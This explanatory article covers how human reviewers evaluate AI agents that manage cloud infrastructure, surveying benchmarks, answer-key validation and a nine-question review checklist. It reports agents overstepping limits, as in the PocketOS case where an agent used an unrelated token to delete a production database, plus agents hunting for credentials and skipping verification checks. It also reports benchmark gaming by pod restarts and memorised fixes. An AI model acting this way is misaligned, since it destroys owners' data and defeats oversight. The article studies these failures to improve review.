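# Human review in the evaluation of AI agents that automate infrastructure

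## Infrastructure agents and how they are tested

An infrastructure agent is a language model that uses tools to provision, configure, operate or repair computing infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks, storage and databases on which other software runs. To evaluate one, engineers give it a problem on real or simulated infrastructure and score what it does. Programs do much of the scoring, because it is easy to write one that checks whether a website is responding again. It is much harder to determine automatically whether the agent was justified in deleting a particular server along the way. Human reviewers handle what programs cannot easily score by judging the tests, the agent's actions and the automatic scores themselves.

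The work starts with provisioning, which means creating and connecting machines and networks. Engineers often do this through infrastructure as code. They describe the state they want in text files, and a tool such as Terraform compares that description with the known state of the cloud, plans the changes and makes them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant structured approach in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*. A provisioning agent writes or edits these files, or issues the equivalent commands directly.

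Agents can also run infrastructure once it exists. Many companies use Kubernetes, a system that spreads applications over a cluster of machines and keeps the requested number of copies of each one running. An agent can rescale, update or reconfigure those applications. Databases need similar care and have their own benchmark, DBA-Bench, which *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites alongside its own 20 human-made repair tasks. When something breaks, the agent does the job of a site reliability engineer (SRE). It starts from an alert, looks for the cause in logs and measurements, and applies a repair. Li and colleagues name agent services for this work from Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and *SRE-Marathon* (2026) adds open-source SRE agents and general coding agents that engineers use on clusters.

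An infrastructure agent's changes persist after it stops, whereas a bad function written by a coding agent can be rejected by a test and thrown away. For this reason, *InfraBench* (2026) makes correctness depend partly on what the agent leaves behind. Other people and agents also use the same resources. Li and colleagues describe two agents working on one virtual machine, a rented computer simulated in software. Agent A is instructed to destroy the machine permanently, and agent B to destroy it and build a replacement. If B acts first, A's command fails because the machine is gone, but A keeps retrying and destroys the replacement once B has built it. If A acts first, B finds the machine missing and recreates it. In both cases one agent undoes the other's work even though each followed its instructions correctly, and the order of their calls determines whether a machine exists at the end.

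Some actions cannot be undone. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes a real outage in which engineers who were shrinking a search database to reduce their cloud bill removed healthy machines by mistake. The outage disrupted service for 180 minutes. In the repair plan, the steps for undoing the deletion of the machines and their disks were both marked "not possible", and a further step was to accept the loss of data. The team later required a 24-hour gap between deleting a machine and deleting its disk. An agent with the same credentials as the engineers could have issued the same commands.

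*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much harder infrastructure work is than coding. It has just over 700 tasks from more than 30 Java and Go projects. In some tasks, the agent fixes a bug or writes a test. In others, it repairs a broken build or monitors a running program for problems such as a memory leak, which requires sampling the program's memory use repeatedly and interpreting the trend. The best agent succeeded on 51.85% of the build tasks, 20.56% of the monitoring tasks, 23.87% of the bug fixes and 13.87% of the test-writing tasks. It did poorly at monitoring but also at ordinary coding in these two languages, so the results do not support a general claim that operations are harder. *DevOps-Gym* also leaves out live cloud interfaces and Kubernetes, where persistence and sharing matter most.

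### One task from starting state to score

*ITBench* includes Kubernetes. Jha and colleagues, most of them at IBM, built it from incidents in IBM's own products, published security rules and cost-management goals. Each scenario is one test situation, with a starting state of the infrastructure, a task or fault, and a definition of success. They write a scenario formally as a tuple ⟨M, E, T, D⟩, where M is the description, E is the environment, T is the set of events that raise the alarm, and D is the desired outcome. M includes the reference answer, which is the accepted cause or end state against which a program or a person scores the agent. For SRE scenarios, D is to clear T in E.

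Scenario 15 uses a Kubernetes cluster that runs a demonstration web shop, together with the usual monitoring tools. A control program deploys all this and then injects the fault, which corrupts web requests between two of the shop's services. The program gives the agent its credentials only after checking that the expected alert has fired.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one scenario. In one run, an agent using the model Llama 3.3 70B asked for the current alerts and received high error rates for the checkout and email services. It looked up the checkout service's configuration, which showed a single running copy. It then stated that the email service had only one copy and might need more memory or more copies, and issued a command that raised the number of email copies from one to two. The alert cleared. The trace is the record of the run, with the commands, their outputs and the agent's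 messages. (Engineers also use "trace" for the path of a single user request through a system.) A person who reads this trace may notice that, at least in the published extract, the agent never looked at the email service's configuration before drawing a conclusion about it, which the outcome alone would not reveal.

After the run, a program called a verifier checks the state of the infrastructure and scores the agent's work. The repair passes because the alerts have cleared. The diagnosis has to match the reference answer, and it fails because the agent named a memory limit as the cause instead of the corrupted requests. The control program then deletes the whole environment.

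The run therefore produced a successful repair and a wrong diagnosis. Jha and colleagues remark that human engineers also restore services without ever finding the cause, and during an outage that may be the right thing to do. But the extra copy of the email service bypassed the fault without removing it, so teams could reasonably score this run differently depending on whether they want the service back quickly or the fault removed. A person has to decide what counts as success before any verifier can score the run. The opposite result also occurs. In scenario 13, GPT-4o found the cause in most of its runs, but none of the tested agents ever repaired it.

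The diagnosis score was also limited when Jha and colleagues published. Their program could compare the component an agent named with the one in the reference answer, but it could not score the agent's free-text explanation of what was wrong with that component. An agent that named the right component for a bad reason would therefore have passed.

Jha and colleagues run each scenario several times and report pass@1, the share of runs that succeed, averaged over all scenarios. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, ran ten times on each of 42 SRE scenarios and scored 13.81% for diagnosis and 11.43% for repair. The 42 scenarios cover 21 faults, each presented once with records of user requests and once without. GPT-4o diagnosed the fault correctly in 18.10% of runs with those records and 9.52% without them, so much of the score depends on what data the agent is given.

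Tests need to be repeated because the same agent can behave differently each time it runs. GPT-4o diagnosed scenario 21 in eight of ten runs and repaired it in five, even with its randomness settings at their minimum. Jha and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the live measurements, such as a processor load of 58% in one run and 71% in another, which are enough to alter the model's output. A reviewer who reads a single trace therefore sees only one of a fairly wide range of possible results.

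The headline figures from *ITBench* also need some care. The first version reported that 13.8% of SRE scenarios were "resolved", but that figure is its diagnosis rate. Jha and colleagues' conference version, which has 102 scenarios instead of 94, gives 11.4%, which agrees with the repair rate in the first version. Both figures are for models that have long since been replaced.

*ITBench-AA* (2026) is a newer version of the dataset, which Artificial Analysis reworked in partnership with IBM. Its 59 tasks are offline snapshots of Kubernetes incidents that an agent can search but not change, so the benchmark tests only diagnosis. An agent that misses any true root cause scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its submitted causes that are correct, so one right answer and one wrong one score 0.5. In one task, users cannot reach an online shop's front page,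 and the reference answer is a network rule that blocks all of the frontend's ports. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in May 2026, averaged 47% over three attempts per task.

According to *ITBench-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis and IBM's announcement of their own benchmark, the penalty for naming extra causes also applies when an agent names the tool that the testers used to inject the fault. That tool did literally cause the incident, but the reference answer excludes it because somebody decided that an engineer in the real situation would have no use for it. The decision seems sensible, but it is a human judgment about what the question means.

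Snapshots take few resources to run and are identical for every agent, but they cannot show what an agent would have broken. Live benchmarks such as *ITBench* and *SREGym* (2026) can show this, though they usually test one fault at a time. *SRE-Marathon* keeps a live system running through overlapping faults and scores the agent from sealed recordings.

### The effect of the interface

The agent in scenario 15 typed commands, and it might have done better or worse with another interface. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, compared interfaces in a small preliminary study on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They built four agents. One wrote Python programs with Azure's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made functions; one typed shell commands; one wrote Terraform files; and one clicked through the web portal. All four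 methods end in the same calls to the provider. The tasks covered only virtual machines: three on provisioning, three on updating existing machines and five on monitoring. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Interface | Provisioning | Updates | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 0.67 (4.5) | 0.67 (2.0) | 0.80 (1.25) |
| Command line | 1.0 (1.6) | 0.67 (3.0) | 0.80 (1.0) |
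| Infrastructure as code | 1.0 (2.0) | 0.33 (5.0) | 0.40 (2.5) |
| Web portal | 0.33 (46.0) | 0.67 (20.0) | 1.0 (2.75) |

The web agent failed at creating several machines but was perfect at monitoring, where the portal already displays what the agent needs. The Terraform agent had trouble with updates because its record of the existing cloud state did not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. But it did best on the one update that required destroying a machine and rebuilding it. It only had to change one attribute in a file, and Terraform did the rest, while the other agents failed at saving the old machine's image. This also makes the change harder to review, since a one-line edit can destroy a server.

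I would not rank the interfaces on this evidence, and neither should a buyer.

The success rates for provisioning and updates are all multiples of a third, as expected if each of the three tasks counted once, so the result of a single task could change the agents' ranking. The web agent also ran on GPT-4o, while the other three used Azure's own Copilot. The study does establish that a score measures a model and its interface together, so an evaluation has to report both.

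### Testing the agent, the approver, or both

In all the tests so far, the agent worked alone. In production, many companies would instead add an approval gate, where the run stops until a reviewer accepts or rejects a proposed action. Adding a gate changes what a test measures, and people often confuse the different things it could measure.

In a hypothetical test, an agent proposes a harmful action in 10 of 100 runs, and a human reviewer stops eight of them. The harm rate is 10% for the agent alone and 2% for the agent and reviewer together, while the reviewer's catch rate is 80%. All three figures are correct, but a vendor who quoted 2% as the agent's safety record would be crediting the agent with the reviewer's work, and the figure would no longer hold once a busier reviewer took over.

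Testing the human reviewer requires a separate test design. Ten bad proposals are too few to measure a reviewer's vigilance well, so testers can add seeded faults, which are known bad actions inserted to see whether the reviewer catches them. Testers also need many harmless proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault but make the agent useless.

*ITBench*, *ITBench-AA* and *DevOps-Gym* all test the agent alone, so a good score on them is not evidence of how well an agent and its approver would perform together, or of how well the approver would perform. Jha and colleagues list the effective use of a human in the loop among their open questions.

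People are still involved in every evaluation, even when the agent works alone. Before a run, they choose the faults, build the scenarios and decide on the reference answers. Tang and colleagues needed more than ten hours of an expert's time to reproduce and validate a single monitoring or build problem, and the coding agents they tried as helpers tended to inject an easier error instead of the real one. During a run, a reviewer may sit at an approval gate. Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), a summary by Yang and colleagues of their own study, recommends this for destructive operations. After a run, reviewers read traces and score what the verifier cannot, such as whether a second copy of the email service was an acceptable response to corrupted requests. If a language model does this scoring instead, reviewers check its verdicts against their own.

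## Expert checks on scenarios and reference answers

An agent can fail a scenario because the agent is weak or because the scenario is broken, and the score doesn't show which. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent succeeds at the task exactly when it has the ability under test, and outcome validity if the evaluation reports a success exactly when the agent succeeded. Programs can help check both, but people who know how the systems behave in production do much of the work.

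### What an expert has to confirm

The fault in the reference answer has to be the one present in the system. An alert that fires before the run, as in *ITBench*, shows that something is wrong but not that the intended fault caused it. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark study, the testers put a defect into a test application's payment service that made it reject every transaction. The defect set off no infrastructure alarms and crashed nothing, but it degraded the checkout, accounting and shipping services. The testers specified the root cause and the blast radius (everything the fault affected) in advance and verified both before each run. They also ran the same application without the defect, under the same traffic and monitoring. The correct answer in those runs is that nothing is wrong, so an agent that always reports a fault fails.

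A scenario also needs a defect that the agent can repair. Engineers often create faults with chaos-engineering tools, which disrupt a system by killing processes or dropping network packets. *SREGym* argues that these tools produce symptoms with no underlying defect, so the only way to end the incident is to stop the tool. It counts six such scenarios among 36 in *ITBench*. The fault-injection software in *ITBench* also runs where an agent can find and disable it, which would end the incident without a repair.

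The most direct way to show that a task can be solved is for a person to solve it using only the instructions, credentials and data that the agent will get. Someone other than the scenario's builder should do this, because the builder knows things that may be missing from the instructions. For example, it would be unfair to fail an agent for adding the extra copy of the email service if its instructions were only to clear the alerts. Such checks are slow, and the *SREGym* team has validated only 90 problems out of 3,623 possible pairs of fault and component.

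The verifier has to accept every valid repair and reject every invalid one, and existing benchmarks have made both kinds of error. According to *SREGym*, an agent can pass eight of 18 repair problems in *ITBench* by repeatedly restarting pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs copies of an application. The restarts clear the alert but don't fix the defect. Other benchmarks compare the agent's diagnosis with a fixed text label and reject correct diagnoses that use a different label for the same fault. An expert can test for both problems before any agent runs by submitting several different valid repairs and several invalid ones, including repeated restarts.

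*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the whole path from cause to symptom in 500 cases, to rule out lucky guesses at the faulty component. The researchers knew which fault had been injected, so they could reason forward from it and verify each step. Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%.

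Finally, the environment should be about as noisy as production. *SREGym* tested agents with and without disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as pod restarts. It injected two random disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnosis fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and OpenAI Codex's fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. All the tested agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw, even if it was noise. Repair rates were less affected, and Claude Code's rose slightly. Leaving out noise therefore mainly inflates diagnosis scores. People who run such systems should judge how much noise is realistic. *InfraBench*, for example, draws on interviews with practitioners.

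Noise makes validation harder, because the fault may not look the same twice. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) uses snapshots for this reason. *SREGym* counters that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to reading logs, whereas the skill worth measuring is probing a system and watching how it responds. An expert validating a live scenario has to run it several times to see whether the fault reliably appears. A snapshot needs only one inspection, but the expert has to make sure that it includes misleading evidence as well as the evidence for the right answer.

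### How flawed problems survived in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, shows how much reviewers can miss. Each problem comes from a resolved issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code, and its change must pass tests it cannot see. Most of the benchmark's flaws come from those tests. The original developers wrote them to check their own fix, and other correct fixes may fail them.

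OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required an exact warning message, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent could not read.

OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to find such flaws. Its engineers first labelled 50 problems and used them to test the candidates. Three developers then separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen problems. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. The worst of the three ratings counted, so a single 2 or 3 removed a problem. OpenAI accepted that this rule would remove some good problems. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed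 68.3% in total. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems and called the set SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. Which problems can be used still depends on the machine that runs them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only the 484 of the 500 problems that the organisation could validate on its own infrastructure.

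OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified when progress on it slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that nobody had asked for. One issue described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

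OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but it audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, and flawed problems should be much more common among those. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, and some of those may be flawed even though models pass them.

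Models can pass a broken problem if the answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it inferred an unstated requirement from the project's release notes, which were in its training data. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced some original fixes or problem details word for word. An audit that covers only failures will miss flawed problems that a model passed because it had memorised them.

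OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Pass rates on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Only those tasks went through two further reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

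Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but neither group reviewed the 445 that the filter passed, so the figures do not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

Models can pass broken tasks, so these tasks do not only lower scores. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks passes about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from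 the projects' histories.

An outside audit had reported weak tests months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, examined 100 randomly chosen problems. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked registration without one. Another set of tests came from a version of the software in which the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail. The audit relied on Claude's analysis of each problem, so it is weaker evidence than a review by a panel of engineers. But a random sample can reveal flaws in tasks that models pass as well as in those they fail. The restart loop in *ITBench* is a flaw in a task that models pass, so a team that investigated only failed runs would miss it.

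### Datadog's reference answers

The SWE-bench problems came with a fix that had worked, but a company that builds scenarios from its own outages has to work out afterwards what went wrong, because nobody injected the fault. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has published the fullest account of how to do this at scale, though no outsider has checked its figures.

Datadog's agent, Bits Investigation, investigates alerts and reports a root cause. Early on, its developers added a feature that gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start. It worked in the few cases they tried, but it pulled in irrelevant data and made other investigations worse. They noticed only when misses became widespread inside the company. *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* (Barton, April 2026) describes the system they built in response.

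Datadog calls each scenario a label, which consists of a reference answer and a "world snapshot". The snapshot preserves the queries the agent would need to find the relevant measurements, logs and events. The agent has access only to the snapshot. Datadog had tried rerunning live investigations, but the systems kept changing and the underlying data expired.

Shan and Ratchford, in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, report that engineers at first wrote the labels by hand from Datadog's own alerts. Across hundreds of teams, the people who had responded to the incidents supplied the answers. They knew the systems and had seen the evidence first-hand. But the work took a lot of engineering time for the number of labels it produced, and the collection still did not represent the range of customers' problems.

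Datadog then built labels from customer feedback. When a customer commented on one of Bits's investigations, the system combined the comment with the investigation's data to produce a reference answer and a snapshot. This increased the rate of label creation about tenfold, but people still had to review the results, and many comments were ambiguous, so reviewers fell behind.

In the third stage, Bits drafted the reference answers. It gathered related signals and turned a vague complaint such as "it was slow" into a statement about delays in a particular service. It then built a causal chain from the alert back to the root cause. Reviewers validated and refined this draft instead of assembling the answer from raw data. Barton reports that validation time per label fell by more than 95% in one week.

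He also reports a roughly 30% improvement in root cause quality, judged by whether the root causes would hold up if reviewers kept asking why. Shan and Ratchford describe an incident that shows why this depth matters. An early version of Bits reported that a pod had crashed because it ran out of memory. This was true, but a later version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory. If the reference answer stopped at the memory shortage, both versions would get full marks.

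The snapshots contained only the signals tied to the root cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Datadog expanded them to include components that belonged to the same team or platform, or had a similar name. Datadog could not recover expired data, so it had to discard and regenerate many old labels. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of labels by 35%.

Barton does not say whether the 11% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. The set of labels changed at the same time, so some of the drop could come from losing easy cases. The comparison in *SREGym* is cleaner because the problems stayed the same and only the noise changed, and its result is in the same direction. Barton adds that the new labels made the evaluations predictive of production behaviour, but he gives no figures.

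### An agent that helps to write its own answer key

Datadog has a reasonable defence of letting Bits draft the answers. Bits drafts them with the customer's feedback, which it never sees during a test, and explaining how a known cause led to an alert is easier than finding the cause. Fang and colleagues also reason forward from a known cause, but they know it because it was injected. Datadog relies on a customer who may be wrong and has usually just read Bits's own conclusion. If the customer accepts a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, it can become the reference answer, and Bits will later pass the scenario by repeating it.

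Blind spots are the most serious risk. In one *SREGym* problem, a faulty disk returned intermittent read errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none of them proposed checking the disk. If an agent like this drafted the reference answer, and the customer's only comment was that the database kept crashing, the draft would probably blame the application. The same agent would then score well on the scenario, while one that found the faulty disk would fail. Datadog uses its labels to decide whether new models improve or harm Bits, so such an error could make a real improvement look like a regression.

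The snapshot could also hide the mistake, because Datadog chooses the extra components by starting from the causal chain in the label. If that chain is wrong, the snapshot may lack the evidence for the true cause, and nobody can retrieve it once the original data expires.

A human reviewer is supposed to catch this, but the 95% time saving makes it hard to know how much reviewing still happens. A label that used to take an hour would now take less than three minutes. Most of the time saved may have been spent collecting graphs and logs, in which case the review loses little. But reviewers given a finished explanation mostly look for errors in it, when they might have found a different cause by starting from the raw data. Barton does not report the share of drafts that reviewers reject or substantially change, which would help show whether the saving comes from faster data collection or weaker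 review.

Datadog's first safeguard was a set of "alignment studies", which compared Bits's root causes with people's judgment. This is the right kind of test, but Barton gives no sample sizes or rates of agreement, and does not say whether the judges reached their own answer before they saw the draft. The second safeguard is to give each label confidence scores for qualities such as thoroughness, specificity and accuracy, and to send labels below a threshold, which Barton does not state, to a person. This should catch vague or incomplete drafts, but it would do little about the faulty disk, where the agent could be thorough and specific but still wrong. Datadog has reduced human review as its confidence in the process has grown.

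OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro used a better procedure. The engineers formed their own judgment from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. Datadog could do the same with a random sample of labels above its threshold, as long as people examined the raw data before it expired. The rate at which their answers contradicted the drafts would be a direct estimate of the share of reference answers that are wrong.

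Scenarios from outside Datadog are another check, because Bits has no part in writing their answers. Sugue (2026), in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, reports that a new in-house model, Scout 1.0, now powers Bits Investigation, and *SREGym* lists that model's release among its uses. Injected faults cannot show whether Datadog's labels are right, but if Bits did much better on those labels than on injected faults of similar difficulty, Datadog would have good reason to recheck the labels.

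## What a reviewer checks in an agent's actions

Even when a scenario and its reference answer are sound, an agent can reach the right end state by an unacceptable route. It may delete data that nobody asked it to delete, use somebody else's password or switch off a protection that was in its way. To catch this, a reviewer can read the actions, at an approval gate or in the finished trace, and work through nine questions:

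1. Did somebody authorise this action?
2. Is this the right target, in the right environment?
3. What is the blast radius?
4. Can the team undo the action, and has anyone tested the backup?
5. Were the agent's credentials and permissions within the scope of the task?
6. Did the agent bypass a safety check?
7. Will the repair survive a restart?
8. Did the agent clean up everything it should have?
9. Is the agent's claim of success true?

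A reviewer can ask questions 1 to 6 about either a proposed action or a finished one, but answering questions 7 to 9 requires examining the system after the agent has finished. Agents have made mistakes covered by each question, and one incident in April 2026 involved most of the first six.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Production is the live system that customers use, as opposed to staging, a separate copy for trying out changes. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April.

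According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) on Railway, which hosted the database. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

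The volume held production data. Crane says Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. He spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew that Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full" and quotes a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms it. Techzine says that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. That agrees with Crane's first post but conflicts with the later accounts, so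 it probably reflects the situation before the recovery.

Reports also differ on what the agent was doing. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" during routine infrastructure optimisation. Crane, whose account is first-hand, mentions no such command and says the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. The difference matters because a vague request to clean up would make the deletion a misinterpretation of an instruction rather than an action nobody requested.

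Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. He adds that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both accounts of the backups may be accurate, since Crane could not use copies that only Railway's staff could reach on the morning after the deletion.

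When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as strong evidence. A reviewer should give it less weight, because a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation for an error when asked, and the reply does not establish what caused the deletion. The deletion request and the token it used are much better evidence.

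### Authority, target and damage

By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS asked for a deletion, so a reviewer could have rejected it on the first question of the checklist alone. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example, adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

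Under Anthropic's rule for such cases, any action that the user's words don't authorise is unauthorised until the user approves it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The rule is too strict for a reviewer to apply to every file an agent opens, but it makes more sense for actions that destroy, expose or interrupt something.

Checking whether a user authorised an action is also hard to automate. Anthropic built a model that blocks dangerous actions and examined cases where it had let one through. In most of them, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a command that overwrites shared history.

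An agent can take the right kind of action on the wrong target. Another user in Anthropic's log told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. At PocketOS, the request identified the volume only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb" and did not include the word "production" or the name of the database. A reviewer who saw only that request would have had to look up the volume's name, owner and environment to know what it would delete. An approval screen could do that lookup automatically.

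A reviewer may learn just as little from the text of a command about how much damage it could do. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as his existing one, DataTalks.Club. The agent had advised against this, but he wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. He forgot to supply Terraform's state file, its record of what already exists, so the agent created duplicates of existing resources. Grigorev stopped it, had it identify the duplicates and then supplied the file.

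He expected the agent to finish removing the duplicates. Instead, it ran Terraform's "destroy" operation, which removes everything listed in the state file. The file covered both websites, so the operation wiped both, including a database with two and a half years of records. The same command would have been harmless with the state file of an empty test project, so a reviewer has to know which file a command will read. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewer should likewise judge the contents of a script that an agent writes and then runs.

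Grigorev had relied on database snapshots for backup, but the agent's command deleted those too. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data in about a day. In both this case and the PocketOS case, the action that deleted the data could also destroy the owner's backups, and the owner recovered only because the provider could retrieve the data. A reviewer should therefore ask where the backup is, whether the proposed action can reach it, and when somebody last restored from it successfully. Grigorev now plans periodic restore tests. Railway has made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were.

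A backup doesn't protect against disclosure. One of Anthropic's agents prepared a command to publish a script on GitHub Gist, an external service, to share it for debugging. The user could later have deleted the script from the site, but not from the computer of anyone who had already copied it.

Reviewers check credentials separately from authorisation because a system can accept a working token even when nobody authorised the request. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. A reviewer can spot this in a trace by noting which credentials the task supplied and checking whether later commands used any others. The search itself is a bad sign, even if the agent finds nothing. Narrower tokens would help. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, and Crane also wants tokens to restrict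 what it can do, so that one made for web domains could never delete storage.

Agents sometimes get around a safety check openly. In Anthropic's log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips verification. An engineer may do the same during an emergency, so the reviewer should find out whether the agent had worked out why the check failed. An agent can also avoid a safeguard without switching anything off. Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, but the older interface that the PocketOS agent called deleted it at once. A reviewer who knew the normal way to delete a volume would have noticed that this request left out the delay.

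Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a harmful action. The agent may be overeager to solve the user's problem, it may misjudge what a resource is for, an attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read, or the agent may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last in practice. A reviewer of a single action rarely has to decide which reason applies, because they should stop the deletion of a production volume in all four cases.

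### An encryption request that deletes a database

Terraform prints a plan before it changes anything, which was supposed to make changes easier to review. The plan is useful only if the reviewer reads the right lines. Suppose a company asks an agent to encrypt its online shop's database, which runs on RDS, Amazon's managed database service. The agent changes the setting "storage_encrypted" from false to true in the Terraform file.

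RDS has long allowed customers to choose encryption for a database only when they create it. Terraform cannot switch it on in the existing database, so it plans to delete that database and create another. A reviewer should confirm this in the documentation for the version in use, since providers do change such limits. An invented plan in Terraform's format would look like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
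-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-EXAMPLE" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A hurried reviewer remembers the request, looks for encryption, finds "false -> true" and approves the change. The one-line edit to the file does what the company asked for, and if the agent has described it as "enables encryption at rest", that description is also true.

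A careful reviewer starts with the symbol "-/+", which means that Terraform will destroy the resource and then create its replacement. The comment "forces replacement" marks the setting that causes this, and the last line shows that one resource will be destroyed. Terraform does not copy the customers' orders to the new database, which will be encrypted but empty unless the configuration restores it from a snapshot.

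The plan hides 48 settings because they have not changed, and the most important ones may be among them. A careful reviewer opens the file to check whether "skip_final_snapshot" is on, which would make Amazon delete the database without saving a final copy, and whether "deletion_protection" is on, which would make Amazon refuse the deletion. They then check that this is the production database and ask when somebody last restored one of its backups.

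The reviewer should reject this plan and ask for a migration, because the company authorised encryption but not the loss of its orders. The usual method is to take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it and restore that copy as a new database. The snapshot won't include orders that arrive after it is taken, so the team has to stop new orders during the move or transfer them separately. Once somebody has compared the records in the two databases, the team can switch the shop to the new one. It should keep the old database until the new one has worked for a while.

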